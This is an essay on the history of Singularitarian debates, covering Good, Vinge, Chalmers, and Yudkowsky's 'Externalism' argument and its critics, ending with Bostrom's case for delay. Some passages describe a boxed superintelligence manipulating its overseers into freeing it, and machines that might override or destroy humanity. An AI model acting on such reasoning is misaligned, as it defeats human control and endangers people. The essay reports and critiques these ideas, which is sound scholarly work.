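# Externalism and other Singularitarian positions on the Singularity as a social goal

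## What the Singularity meant and who argued about it

The technological Singularity is the creation of intelligence greater than any human's, and the changes that follow. Most writers on it have asked whether and when it will happen. In the 1990s and 2000s, a small group also asked whether people should try to bring it about, speed it up, steer it, delay it or leave it alone. Nearly all of them were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, and they did much of their arguing on one email list.

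### The intelligence explosion

The reasoning is older than the name. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) notes that in 1951 Alan Turing already expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and at some stage to take control. The version that later writers quote comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make.

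In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument in three premises. He defines AI as a machine of at least ordinary human intelligence, AI+ as a machine more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, so there will be AI++. A critic can reject any premise, or reject the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared, which Chalmers adopts only to keep the argument simple.

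Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings, and Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. This qualification matters more than the premises for anyone asking what people should do, because disinclination and prevention are choices, so people could refuse the explosion even if the argument for it is sound.

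Chalmers separates all this from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager writing on the web, briefly described the idea in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines of human ability take over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so speed would pass every finite limit within that time. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, though it may still allow speeds and intelligence far beyond human levels.

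People who retell the story tend to leave out two of Good's remarks. One is the condition he attached to the "last invention" line, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers ends the quotation just before this condition, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The other is the first sentence of Good's paper, where he was already treating the machine as something to aim for soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

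### Vinge's forecast and Vinge's doubts

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term "Singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece and popularized it ten years later with a paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely linked with computers that each pair counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain itself.

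Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, even if every government in the world understood the threat and lived in fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures somebody else makes it first. His argument rests on incentives alone. The only prohibition he mentions comes from fiction, and he examines no real case of a technology that states tried to hold back.

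He was equally doubtful that the machine could be contained once built. He argued that if you were locked in a house with only a thin data link to masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years of your own time you could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He also doubted that building rules into the machine's mind would work, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more able machines.

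Vinge stopped short of fatalism. He wrote that small things start avalanches, and that the people who start the Singularity have some freedom to set its initial conditions. He suggested doing so through "intelligence amplification", which meant improving human minds instead of building one from nothing. His examples included better interfaces, human–computer teams at chess tournaments, the internet, and eventually direct links to the nervous system. He expected this to be easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped to show that it was safer, but by the end of the paper he could not. Amplifying individuals might create what one of his reviewers saw as a sinister elite. Humans are also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so a creature built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Vinge concluded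 only that people should consider amplification projects and that these might add options. He left open whether enhanced humans or machines should come first, and this became one of the main quarrels of the next decade.

Vinge was also unsure what to wish for. His worst case included human extinction and, possibly more frightening, human-like minds bred for use as components. In his best case, humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly. But a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have with the person it started as.

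Five years later, Vinge, the person most closely identified with the idea, ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood in a message forwarded to the Extropians, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998). The most probable was a very "hard takeoff", a change over hours or weeks instead of years, arising from finely distributed computer systems. The second most probable, ahead of any other version, was that there would be no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

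### One word, several claims

By the late 1990s, people were using "Singularity" to mean quite different things. In a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the claim that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, that can be used to predict dates. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, gives an example. It estimates the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁷ bits per second. For the cost of employing one engineer in 1998, a company could buy a hundred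 personal computers, which together managed about 2 × 10¹² bits per second, about 50,000 times too little. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close the gap in 32 years. The FAQ reports that the most common guess among Extropians was 2035. The calculation covers only hardware and leaves out whether anyone will know what program to run, which Vinge thought was the most likely point of failure.

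The core claim of Vinge's event-horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that we cannot predict this future at all, just as you cannot predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as it does.

Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence, creating a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction past the critical point, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

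Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that the new minds won't speed up progress beyond the existing trend. Hibbert and colleagues used "Singularity" in another sense, for the moment when progress is fastest, just before natural limits slow it down. Yudkowsky complained that this was a definition without an argument.

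Even an agreed definition of the Singularity would not have settled what people wanted from it. In *Re: Extropianism and Transhumanism* (1998), Yudkowsky described himself as "a fanatic Singularitarian" who wanted something smarter, more powerful and more ethical than himself to exist, and who did not care what happened to the human race or to himself afterwards. Three months earlier, in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a contributor who signed as den Otter (1998) had told him: "I want to be there when SI [superintelligence] is born, nothing less." Both wanted superhuman minds to exist, but den Otter saw little point in this unless he survived it, while Yudkowsky would have accepted his own death to bring it about.

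### The Extropians and their list

They were writing to the Extropians list, where most of the early arguments took place. The word "transhumanism" goes back at least to the biologist Julian Huxley in 1957, but Bostrom credits its first modern definition to Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California. More and Tom Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, making up the title as an opposite of "entropy", and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Their school of transhumanism was optimistic and, at first, plainly libertarian, and its written principles included "spontaneous order". Perry Metzger started the email list in 1991, according to More's *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* (2001).

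Subscribers did not have to agree with any of it. When the institute split the list in 1998, More opened the main branch to Extropians, non-Extropians and "anti-Extropian alike" (*META: Extropians list to become two lists*, 1998). *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, an online archive, holds 256,000 messages from twenty years of the list and its successor. Bostrom, who was on the list, says the quality varied, "putting it mildly", but judges the best threads well ahead of anything in print on the same subjects.

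The economist Robin Hanson tried to organize the discussion by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and everyone then moved to the list for two weeks of open debate in September. Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) quotes Hanson's conclusion from those weeks that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Many preferred to discuss their own concept of the Singularity instead of Vinge's.

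These are the people whose positions matter most in what follows:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, later at the Singularity Institute, who changed his mind more than once.
- Den Otter, his most persistent opponent on the list from the side of self-interest.
- Nick Bostrom, who with David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the movement more academic respectability.
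- Max More and Robin Hanson, who both doubted that the Singularity was a good thing to organise one's thinking around.
- Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, AI researchers who cared about the growth of mind beyond the human.
- Ray Kurzweil, and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who read the same trends with hope and with dread.
- James Hughes, a sociologist and organiser in the World Transhumanist Association, who pressed the political questions.

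### From forecast to goal

The word "Singularitarian" also shifted from describing a forecast to describing a goal. Mark Plus coined it in 1991 for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity, according to the definitions Yudkowsky posted in *Re: Transhumanist Definitions* (2001). Plus did little with the word. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, asked him for ownership of it and got it, as he recalls in a passage quoted in an Alignment Forum wiki entry. By 2000 he was using it for an activist who works to bring about a Singularity. Kurzweil later broadened it again to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

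An astronomer can predict an eclipse without approving of it or doing anything about it, and a believer can expect the Singularity in the same way. An activist who treats the Singularity as a social goal also holds that people ought to spend effort and money, and perhaps take risks, because of it. That view needs reasons beyond trends in computing power. The disputes over those reasons concerned four questions, which the disputants often failed to separate.

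I. J. Good thought the Singularity was desirable because human survival depended on it. Vernor Vinge suspected that the result would be too strange to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil.

Writers disagreed about whose interests the Singularity should serve. In 1998, Yudkowsky attached no weight to the survival of the people who built the superintelligence. Den Otter wanted the Singularity for himself and for whoever joined him in a "Singularity Club". A third position, that it should benefit everyone alive, including those who never asked for it, appears in Vinge's best case. This position raises problems of consent and distribution that don't arise for the other two.

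People who want the Singularity can disagree most about how soon it should come. Yudkowsky feared that the world would destroy itself in a nuclear or nanotechnological war if superintelligence took too long. Den Otter, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999), held that a rational person would do almost anything to delay it until able to "transcend" in person. The year before, he had compared the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra time needed to enhance humans with the chance that an AI built sooner would kill everyone. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had figures for either risk.

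Another dispute was over who should steer the Singularity, and whether anyone could. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not command the future even if he had the finished code of a self-improving AI; at most he could choose among possibilities that already existed. Den Otter replied that whoever starts a Singularity with an AI does give up control, but that people who enhance themselves keep some chance of directing events. The answer affects how much the previous question matters. If nobody can steer, delay gives its supporters little more than some extra years of ordinary life, but if somebody can, those years are when they would learn how.

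## Externalism: creating a superintelligence to find out what is right

In 1998, Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians that he did not care what happened to the human race. When some of them asked what he did care about, he answered that neither he nor anyone else knew what was worth caring about, and that this was the reason to build a superintelligence. That December he set this out as a three-step argument, the "Interim logic", and called the assumptions that went with it "Externalism".

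The argument began when Paul Hughes, a subscriber (not the sociologist James Hughes), wrote that if he had to choose between logic and survival he would pick survival every time. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that evolution had built human goals for its own ends, in the days of hunter-gatherer tribes. People who put survival first may think themselves shrewd, he said, but they are "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He believed that goals have real counterparts outside us, much as the things we see usually correspond to physical objects, so picking the wrong goal is like having a hallucination. He said his own top goal, the Singularity, came from a chain of pure logic, and he dared anyone to produce a shorter chain that didn't assume its conclusion. Another subscriber, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked to see Yudkowsky's chain.

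### The Interim logic

The chain that Yudkowsky (1998) posted in reply begins with a blank slate: no goals and no values of any kind.

Step 2 adds to the slate a goal with some value, though nobody knows what the goal is. Either at least one goal has some value, which Yudkowsky calls P, or every goal has zero value. If every goal has zero value, so does every action, and that possibility adds zero to both sides when we compare two actions. We can therefore choose as if P were certain, whatever its probability. Yudkowsky said that this doesn't prove P, only that we lose nothing by acting on it.

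Step 3 connects this unknown goal to something people can do. It relies on two claims about the physical world, which Yudkowsky thought very probable but too complex to defend in an email. The first is that a superintelligence is the best way to discover what has value, and the second is that it will try to get the values right and then choose by them. If both hold, creating a superintelligence is worth doing whatever the unknown goal turns out to be.

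He is more hesitant in his plain-language summary than in the steps. He thought a superintelligence could work out what life is for, or at least he wrote, "I don't see any way to figure it out without superintelligence". He also thought it would do what is right, or at least he saw nothing else for it to do. So he held both halves of step 3 partly because he hadn't thought of an alternative.

Some made-up numbers help to show which parts of the argument its conclusion depends on. Suppose that, if anything has value at all, a superintelligence that finds the right goal and acts on it is worth 100, and leaving the world unchanged is worth 10. Let *p* be the probability that something has value. Building the superintelligence then has an expected value of 100*p*, and leaving the world unchanged has an expected value of 10*p*. Building it is worth ten times as much whether *p* is 90% or 1%, so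 up to this point the argument works as claimed.

Now suppose the machine might learn what is right but not do it. Let *q* be the probability that it acts on what it knows, and suppose that otherwise it turns the world to some other purpose, with a value of −50. Building the machine is then worth *p* × (100*q* − 50(1 − *q*)), or *p* × (150*q* − 50). This is more than 10*p* only when *q* is above 40%.

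| Probability that anything has value (*p*) | Probability that the machine acts on what it knows (*q*) | Build | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90 | 9 |
| 1% | 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 30% | −4.5 | 9 |
| 1% | 30% | −0.05 | 0.1 |

The ranking depends on *q* and on how bad a failure would be but, as Yudkowsky said, not on *p*. The Interim logic includes nothing about either factor except the assertion that a superintelligence would try to choose correctly.

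### What Externalism assumed

Yudkowsky listed two assumptions alongside the steps. The "logical assumption", LA1, is that moral questions have real answers, which are unique and do not depend on the observer or on our opinions. A real answer, in his sense, is a theorem, an experimentally provable law or a physical object that matches our goals closely enough for us to regard the goals as imperfect approximations of it. The "rational assumption", RA1, reads: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." He complained that earlier philosophers had tried to prove a morality, when all anyone can do is assign probabilities.

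Yudkowsky called the pair Externalism and said that they were not strictly part of the Singularity argument, only what people must assume in order to debate morality rationally. His argument depends on them more than this suggests. When Bostrom objected that we do know some simple moral truths, Yudkowsky granted that if RA1 is wrong "it takes my argument with it". He added that a radio message from space containing the meaning of life would have the same effect, since nobody would need to build anything to find it out.

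His defence of LA1 is odd, and it becomes important later. If LA1 is false, he wrote, he can do whatever he wants and there is no true reason why he is wrong. He wants to behave as if LA1 were true, so that behaviour is rational whatever the probability of LA1.

In January 1999 James Ganong wrote to the list that he could point to no book proving murder wrong, and could only work for a world in which people make it wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the fallacy was to suppose that anybody knows what objective morality is. If he knew, he would be building superintelligences "for quite different reasons". He then gave Externalism as three rules:

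1. Morality is a reality outside us, the same for every observer, and asking what to do now is the same kind of question as asking how much a particle weighs.
2. Nobody knows yet what it says, so any statement about it is a guess, as statements in science are.
3. Our instincts can't affect it, so it is probably as strange as quantum physics or general relativity.

The last rule doesn't follow from the others. Our instincts can't affect gravity either, yet people are fairly good at catching balls because gravity influenced how those instincts evolved. Whether morality also influenced any of our instincts is an open question, and the rule assumes an answer without justifying it.

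The day after posting the rules, Yudkowsky explained how Externalism differs from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Utilitarians assume that happiness is good, but an Externalist wants a justification for that too. He argued that a programmer would have to give a utilitarian AI an initial goal called "happiness" and assign it a positive value without justification, whereas an Externalist AI could start with every goal at zero. He appealed to Occam's razor, calling his doctrine what remains of utilitarianism once you "prune the unnecessary assumptions".

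Yudkowsky meant this literally, as a design. In a message of February 1999, he argued that a general AI would come up with goals even if nobody gave it any. If it has a rule of thumb such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it", it will value thinking about whatever the goal may be. He admitted that this case was trivial. Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, he compared two imaginary machines. One, which he named after Bostrom, has the built-in goal of maximizing joy, and its programmers have stopped it from checking the justifications for that goal. The other has the Interim logic and must treat the link between pleasure and good as a hypothesis. Both have the same list of precautions, such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans".

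The appeal to Occam's razor is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky replaced one assumption about value, that happiness is good, with several about the world. He had to assume, as a utilitarian does not, that a unique answer exists in some form a mind can discover, that a superintelligence will discover it, and that the superintelligence will then obey it.

Yudkowsky was still confident in September 1999. In a message that den Otter quoted, he wrote that Singularitarianism was better than transhumanism and that "Externalist Singularitarianism" was better than the ordinary kind, because it had "greater logical rigor and promotes stronger minds". Den Otter called Externalism a figment of the imagination and advised Yudkowsky to "get Internalist", meaning to start from enlightened self-interest.

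### Starting from nothing

Paul Hughes objected to the reason for having a blank slate. Yudkowsky rejected ordinary human goals because evolution had produced them, but Hughes (1998), in *Singularity of another kind*, pointed out that evolution also produced the brain that does the logic. Everything we can think about passes through that same brain, so Hughes saw no reason to treat "pure logic" as less arbitrary than the wish to live. He was surer of his own awareness than of anything else, and he preferred to keep it rather than lose it to an "arguably greater" intelligence.

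Yudkowsky replied that doubt of this kind would make debate impossible. If Plato had been shown the evidence for atoms, he could have said that nothing is certain, so he would go on believing in earth, air, fire and water, which he could see. Yudkowsky also thought that Hughes was confusing certainty with value. He was more certain that the Second World War had happened than that superintelligence was possible, but he didn't prefer the war for that reason. He put the chance of a Singularity between 30% and 80%, and would have wanted one even if the chance were only 30%.

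Yudkowsky was plainly right about certainty and value, but only half right about evolution. We have good reason to trust evolved brains about rocks and predators, because our ancestors' brains received information from them and the ones that got it wrong did badly. A defender of logic can build on that. Nobody has a comparable account of how information from an objective morality reached us, and Yudkowsky was saying so himself within days. This helps his case against trusting human goals, but it undercuts his comparison between goals and eyesight, since what we see corresponds to objects because light travels from them to us.

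Yudkowsky then asked Hughes to compare two of his own estimates. Assuming that life has some meaning, Yudkowsky put the probability that the Singularity is good at 98%, and the probability that human awareness is good at only 40%. The Interim logic gives some basis for the first figure. The second is hard to reconcile with starting from a blank slate, because someone who has no idea what is good has nothing from which to derive 40%.

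### Does the case where nothing matters drop out?

Step 2 divides the possibilities in two. Fabulich (1999) objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that there are more than two, because a goal may have value for one person and for nobody else. "My subjective goals are very real goals", he wrote, and their value does not drop out of the sum as zeros do. He imagined an AI that breaks him down for spare parts, an outcome that the AI values positively and he values negatively. If value is relative to the agent, both are correct, and he would be right not to help build such a machine.

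Logically, "some goal has value" and "no goal has value" cover every case. But if the first includes goals that matter only to Fabulich, step 3 no longer works, because there may be no single answer for the machine to find and act on. Step 3 needs P to mean that some goal has *objective* value, and then P and "no goal has value" leave out the case where goals matter only to particular people.

The earlier numbers show the size of the gap. Let *p* again be the probability of objective value, with the risk of disobedience ignored, and let *s* be the probability that value is relative to the agent. Suppose that if value is agent-relative, the spare-parts outcome is certain and is worth −100 to Fabulich, while being left alone is worth 10. Building then has an expected value of 100*p* − 100*s*, and leaving alone has an expected value of 10*p* + 10*s*. If *p* is 20% and *s* is 10%, building scores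 10 and leaving alone scores 3. If both are 10%, building scores 0 and leaving alone scores 2. The remaining 70% or 80%, where nothing matters, doesn't affect the comparison, as promised. But Fabulich still has to judge how likely objective value is compared with agent-relative value, which step 2 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Dubrovsky had made a similar point in December: if there are many moral answers, each binding on a different observer, then LA1 is false and you can still be in the wrong. Yudkowsky agreed and offered to change his wording from "observer-independent" to "opinion-independent". He then argued from probability instead. Evolution gave us goals centred on ourselves because genes compete with one another, he said, and it would be a strange coincidence if reality were built the same way. He saw no such scenario that was both plausible and counted strongly against the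 Singularity. That is a fair reply, but it is an estimate, and Fabulich's spare-parts case shows how someone could reach a different one.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky had retreated further. He answered Fabulich within hours that the old text was out of date and that he had "decoupled" the design from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option in any choice is "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" if they liked. This lets the AI start work without taking a side in moral philosophy, but it doesn't answer Fabulich's objection, since the option most correct to the AI may well be the one involving the spare parts.

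Emmanuel Charpentier, who liked the logic but hated its conclusion, compared it to Pascal's wager, which says to believe in God because you lose nothing if you are wrong and gain heaven if you are right. The comparison is inexact because Pascal's argument needs an infinite prize to outweigh a small probability, whereas in the Interim logic the probability cancels and the prize can be any size. Yudkowsky argued against Pascal that other belief systems, which are more probable and need fewer assumptions, also offer infinite payoffs and cancel out the Christian one. Pascal had left out these possibilities, and Fabulich similarly objected that step 2 leaves some out.

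Academic philosophers later examined the same argument. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argued that when deciding how to act, we should set aside any theory on which no action is better than another, however probable the theory is. This is very close to Yudkowsky's step 2. For theories on which our options differ only a little, he held that we have to weigh the theory's probability against the size of the difference.

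William MacAskill replied in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He also raised a problem for including moral uncertainty in expected value calculations. In step 2, for example, Yudkowsky wrote a zero in the column for "nothing has value". But a nihilist, who thinks there are no facts about value, might say that the column should be empty. A sum with an empty term is undefined, so even a small chance of nihilism would leave the expected value undefined.

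Joe Carlsmith's *Against the normative realist's wager* also criticizes the wager. It argues against people who think that objective moral facts that can't be reduced to natural ones probably don't exist, but who act as if they did because otherwise nothing matters. (Yudkowsky's LA1 is a slightly different view because it allowed morality to be a physical object, but Carlsmith thinks most of his points apply to other versions too.) Carlsmith imagines that an angel, Martha, who knows the truth about ethics, offers you a deal. You get a hundred dollars if the realist is right, but otherwise she burns you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. If you put realism at 1% and nihilism at 99%, the deal is worth one dollar on the wager's arithmetic, and you should take it.

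Carlsmith thinks this is a terrible deal, for two reasons. The obvious one is that nobody should rule out the case missing from Fabulich's argument, in which things matter even though realism is false. He has Martha offer two buttons to make people state their odds. The red one saves one life if realism is true, and the blue one saves *N* lives if it is false. Someone who gives 10% to realism, 1% to things mattering in a purely natural world and 89% to nihilism should be indifferent when *N* is 10. If *N* is nine, this person presses red, preferring a 10% chance of saving one life to a 90% chance of saving nine. Carlsmith would press blue even if *N* were one half.

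The other reason is that nihilism does not imply indifference. Nihilism is the view that there are no facts about what matters, whereas "indifference-ism" is the view that there are such facts and they require indifference to everything. If nihilism were true, most people would still want very badly not to burn, but a decision procedure that counts only what *should* happen would give their wishes no weight.

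An anonymous reader argued under the essay that people's wants count for nothing in a nihilist world. Wanting to free a trapped deer there supports freeing it no more than it supports reading *Hamlet*, because supporting an action means giving a reason for it, and in that world there are no reasons. This is consistent, and it may be why the wager keeps attracting people. But Yudkowsky can't use this argument, given how he defended LA1. Asked what to do if there is no objective morality, he said that he could do what he wanted, and that he wanted to act as if there were one. If wants can decide the matter, then Paul Hughes, who wanted to stay alive, could oppose the Singularity in that case without being wrong. So the defence of LA1 works only for people who already want what Yudkowsky wanted.

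Yudkowsky's "every goal has zero value" sounds more like indifference-ism than nihilism, which would help his argument somewhat. On that reading, every goal really would have zero value, and Carlsmith concedes that a deal like Martha's is then harder to refuse. But he also considers indifference-ism very implausible, so most of the probability that step 2 has to rule out is on nihilism. By September 2000, Yudkowsky accepted that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life", one of several changes on the way to abandoning Externalism.

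### Would it know, and would it care?

Dubrovsky asked how Yudkowsky could assume that the value of the unknown goal was positive. Perhaps discovering the meaning of life would be bad. Yudkowsky replied that we can't know whether life is good or bad, but that it is "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find out which and act on it. This answer holds if the superintelligence can find out and does act on what it finds, but Fabulich doubted both.

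Yudkowsky had said he wanted to jump out of every system of values and choose the real answer. Fabulich wrote, "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." He thought that any mind, however clever, judges a new system by the standards it already has, and that a mind which jumped out of everything would have no logic left to reason with.

Yudkowsky replied that scientists judge each new opinion by their last one, but still drift towards the truth because perception and experiment give them information about it. He called these a "gate". He admitted that morality has no gate, because nobody can test the value of a choice by experiment and no moral opinion appears closer to the truth than any other. He did not know how to open one and suspected that human minds never could, so he concluded that it was time to build a different kind of mind.

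Fabulich asked why anyone should think a superintelligence could find out what is right. This seems to me the hardest objection to the first half of step 3.

On Yudkowsky's own account, people lack evidence in ethics, and more intelligence does not supply it, just as a cleverer astronomer still needs light from the star. He could answer that a superintelligence might notice a kind of evidence we can't conceive of. That is possible, but it is only a hope about something unknown, whereas step 3 called it very probable.

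Fabulich also doubted that a superintelligence would care about what is right. He argued that people whose lives have no objective meaning still have aims and pursue them. He called this following one's own interests, in a sense broad enough to include Mother Teresa. Yudkowsky had said that he saw nothing for a superintelligence to do except what is right, but it could follow its own interests instead, and would presumably be better at that than we are.

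The name "Externalism" is a trap for readers who know some academic philosophy. In metaethics, the study of what morality is, an externalist about motivation holds that a moral judgement need not move the person who makes it. You can sincerely judge that you ought to give to charity and feel no pull to do so. An internalist holds that a sincere judgement brings at least some motivation with it. Yudkowsky's word has nothing to do with this. He meant that morality lies outside our heads. (Den Otter's self-interested "Internalist" is different again.)

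The Interim logic requires a superintelligence that does what is right because it has seen that it is right, so Yudkowsky's Externalism is also incompatible with academic externalism, at least for superintelligences. Bostrom took the academic externalist's side when he told Yudkowsky that knowing the good and being moved by it are separate questions. Yudkowsky (1998) quotes this and replies that programmers should make the AI seek correct answers instead of giving it a fixed set. He expected a mind built that way to correct its errors, and feared that one built on arbitrary commands would magnify them. That may be a reason to prefer the first design, but it doesn't show that a machine that has found a correct moral answer will want to carry it out.

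In January 1999 Yudkowsky dealt with the problem by defining objective morality. He told Keith Elis that he meant an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to our goals and "which motivates superintelligences". The next day, when challenged to give a non-circular definition, he proposed "the set of choices made by an SI". In his view, either all superintelligences would make the same choices, or there would at least be some choices that they all ruled out.

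If morality is defined as whatever superintelligences choose, then they always choose rightly, and *q* is 100%. But the doctrine was attractive because, under LA1, the moral facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, and this definition makes them depend on the choices of certain machines. If every superintelligence agreed to take Fabulich apart for spare parts, that would be right by definition, but knowing this would give him no reason to accept it. Without this definition, whether the machines choose rightly is again a question of fact.

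Yudkowsky could see some of this. He recalled that he had once predicted that the "Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, and had been happy about it until he admitted that he had no idea what "ethical" meant. He now saw that he had really predicted enormous powers pursuing a purpose he couldn't foresee, "with no reason not to flatten anything in their way", and had believed that this would be good. He also put to Elis a puzzle that he said made his head spin. If the logical thing for superintelligences is to wipe out the species that made them, and that species can see this, it won't make them. A future superintelligence would therefore benefit from not being the sort of mind that follows such logic. Yet once it exists it can do as it likes, and its makers know that too.

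### Why the end did not justify every means

Yudkowsky denied that accepting the Interim logic gives someone permission to do anything that brings a superintelligence closer. Dubrovsky had suggested that even if there is an objective morality, it might require us to act as if there weren't. Yudkowsky agreed completely, for the practical reasons that people who behave as though the Singularity overrides everything else are likely to end up in prison, and that you have to respect what others want to get along with them.

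He put it more firmly to Bostrom: "For me, the ends cannot justify the means". He reasoned that game theory still applies to any being short of superintelligence, by which he meant the logic of cooperation, in which people who break the common rules lose everyone else's trust and help. He thought it at least 90% likely that torturing innocent people for fun is not right, and it also violated social cooperation, so he would "cheerfully shoot such a torturer". He would not grossly violate the ordinary morality of pleasure and pain merely to reach the Singularity.

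Game theory gives people a reason to restrain themselves only to the extent that others can find out what they did and respond. That will stop someone from robbing a bank to pay for AI research. It is much less likely to stop a programmer who is about to switch on a machine that nobody will be able to punish, and his critics cared most about this second act.

He gave Hughes a different reason, which doesn't depend on getting caught. He argued that humans have a dismal record of deciding that some end justifies some means, so they should leave such decisions to superintelligence if at all possible. His example was the extermination of the Neanderthals by the Cro-Magnons, which he treated as historical fact. He could not say whether he would cause or prevent it if he had the power, and he would not decide unless he had to. He said he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself. He was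 only willing to accept that it might be right, and to defer to a superintelligence even if he knew that everyone would die as a result.

This distinguishes doing a thing from handing the decision to somebody else, and it's doubtful that the distinction is enough to remove responsibility. If you appoint a judge knowing what the sentence will be, you are partly responsible for it. Yudkowsky rejected this outright, and did not consider himself responsible for an ethical superintelligence's actions even if he had built it and correctly predicted what it would do. However, he disclaimed responsibility only for an *ethical* superintelligence. In the same message he conceded that if superintelligences turned out not to be bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", and that he saw no way of finding out except to try.

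## Nick Bostrom: delay is worth it if it makes the outcome safer

Yudkowsky thought the only way to find out whether superintelligences would be moral was to build one. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought it would be useful to wait a while first and spend the time making the machine safer. The two argued about it on the Extropians list from 4 to 7 December 1998, just after Yudkowsky posted the Interim logic.

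Bostrom was not against the Singularity. He wanted humanity to get better at working out what to do next, through education, research, betting markets on disputed ideas and, eventually, superintelligence. But he also wanted the people already alive to survive the change and to upload, or copy their minds into computers.

### Four days in December

Bostrom first disputed RA1, the assumption that nobody knows what is right. He told Yudkowsky that people may lack details and certainty, but probably everyone on the list knew that torturing innocent people for fun is wrong, and they could no doubt list many other moral statements they all accepted. If so, these shared beliefs have to count when people decide about the Singularity. If they include giving people who are alive now a chance to live on afterwards, then it matters when the Singularity comes and how hard anyone pushes for it. Bostrom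 was "pretty sure" that if postponing it by one year would dramatically improve everybody's chances of survival, the right thing would be to wait.

The torture example shows only that we know something about morality, while Bostrom's argument requires that we know something about the value of survival. But that is a small step, because killing six billion people who want to go on living is about as clearly wrong as torture. Bostrom also answered the objection that our wish to survive is an arbitrary product of evolution. He said that the laws of physics might be arbitrary too, but they are still real, and that since "good" is a word in a human language, it would be no surprise if its meaning had something to do with human concerns. On 9 December he wrote that he wasn't claiming there were objective truths in ethics, only that if there are any, the wrongness of torture for fun is fairly sure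 to be one of them.

Yudkowsky replied to the opening message about three hours later. He said he became convinced of something only when he couldn't think of a plausible alternative, and he could think of several about torture. He suggested that intensity of experience might be the ultimate good, or that the torturer's joy might count and the victim's pain might not. He mocked the point about human language by imagining someone five hundred years earlier defending a flat Earth in the same words. The parody works if morality, like the shape of the Earth, existed before anyone had an opinion about it, but Bostrom hadn't granted that.

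Yudkowsky's main answer to the proposed delay was to leave morality to the superintelligence. He argued that if saving the people now alive is the right thing to do, the superintelligence will recognize that and do it, so we don't need to impose our guesses. This doesn't settle when to launch, because people have to choose a date before there is a superintelligence to consult, and if the launch kills everyone, the mistake can't be corrected later.

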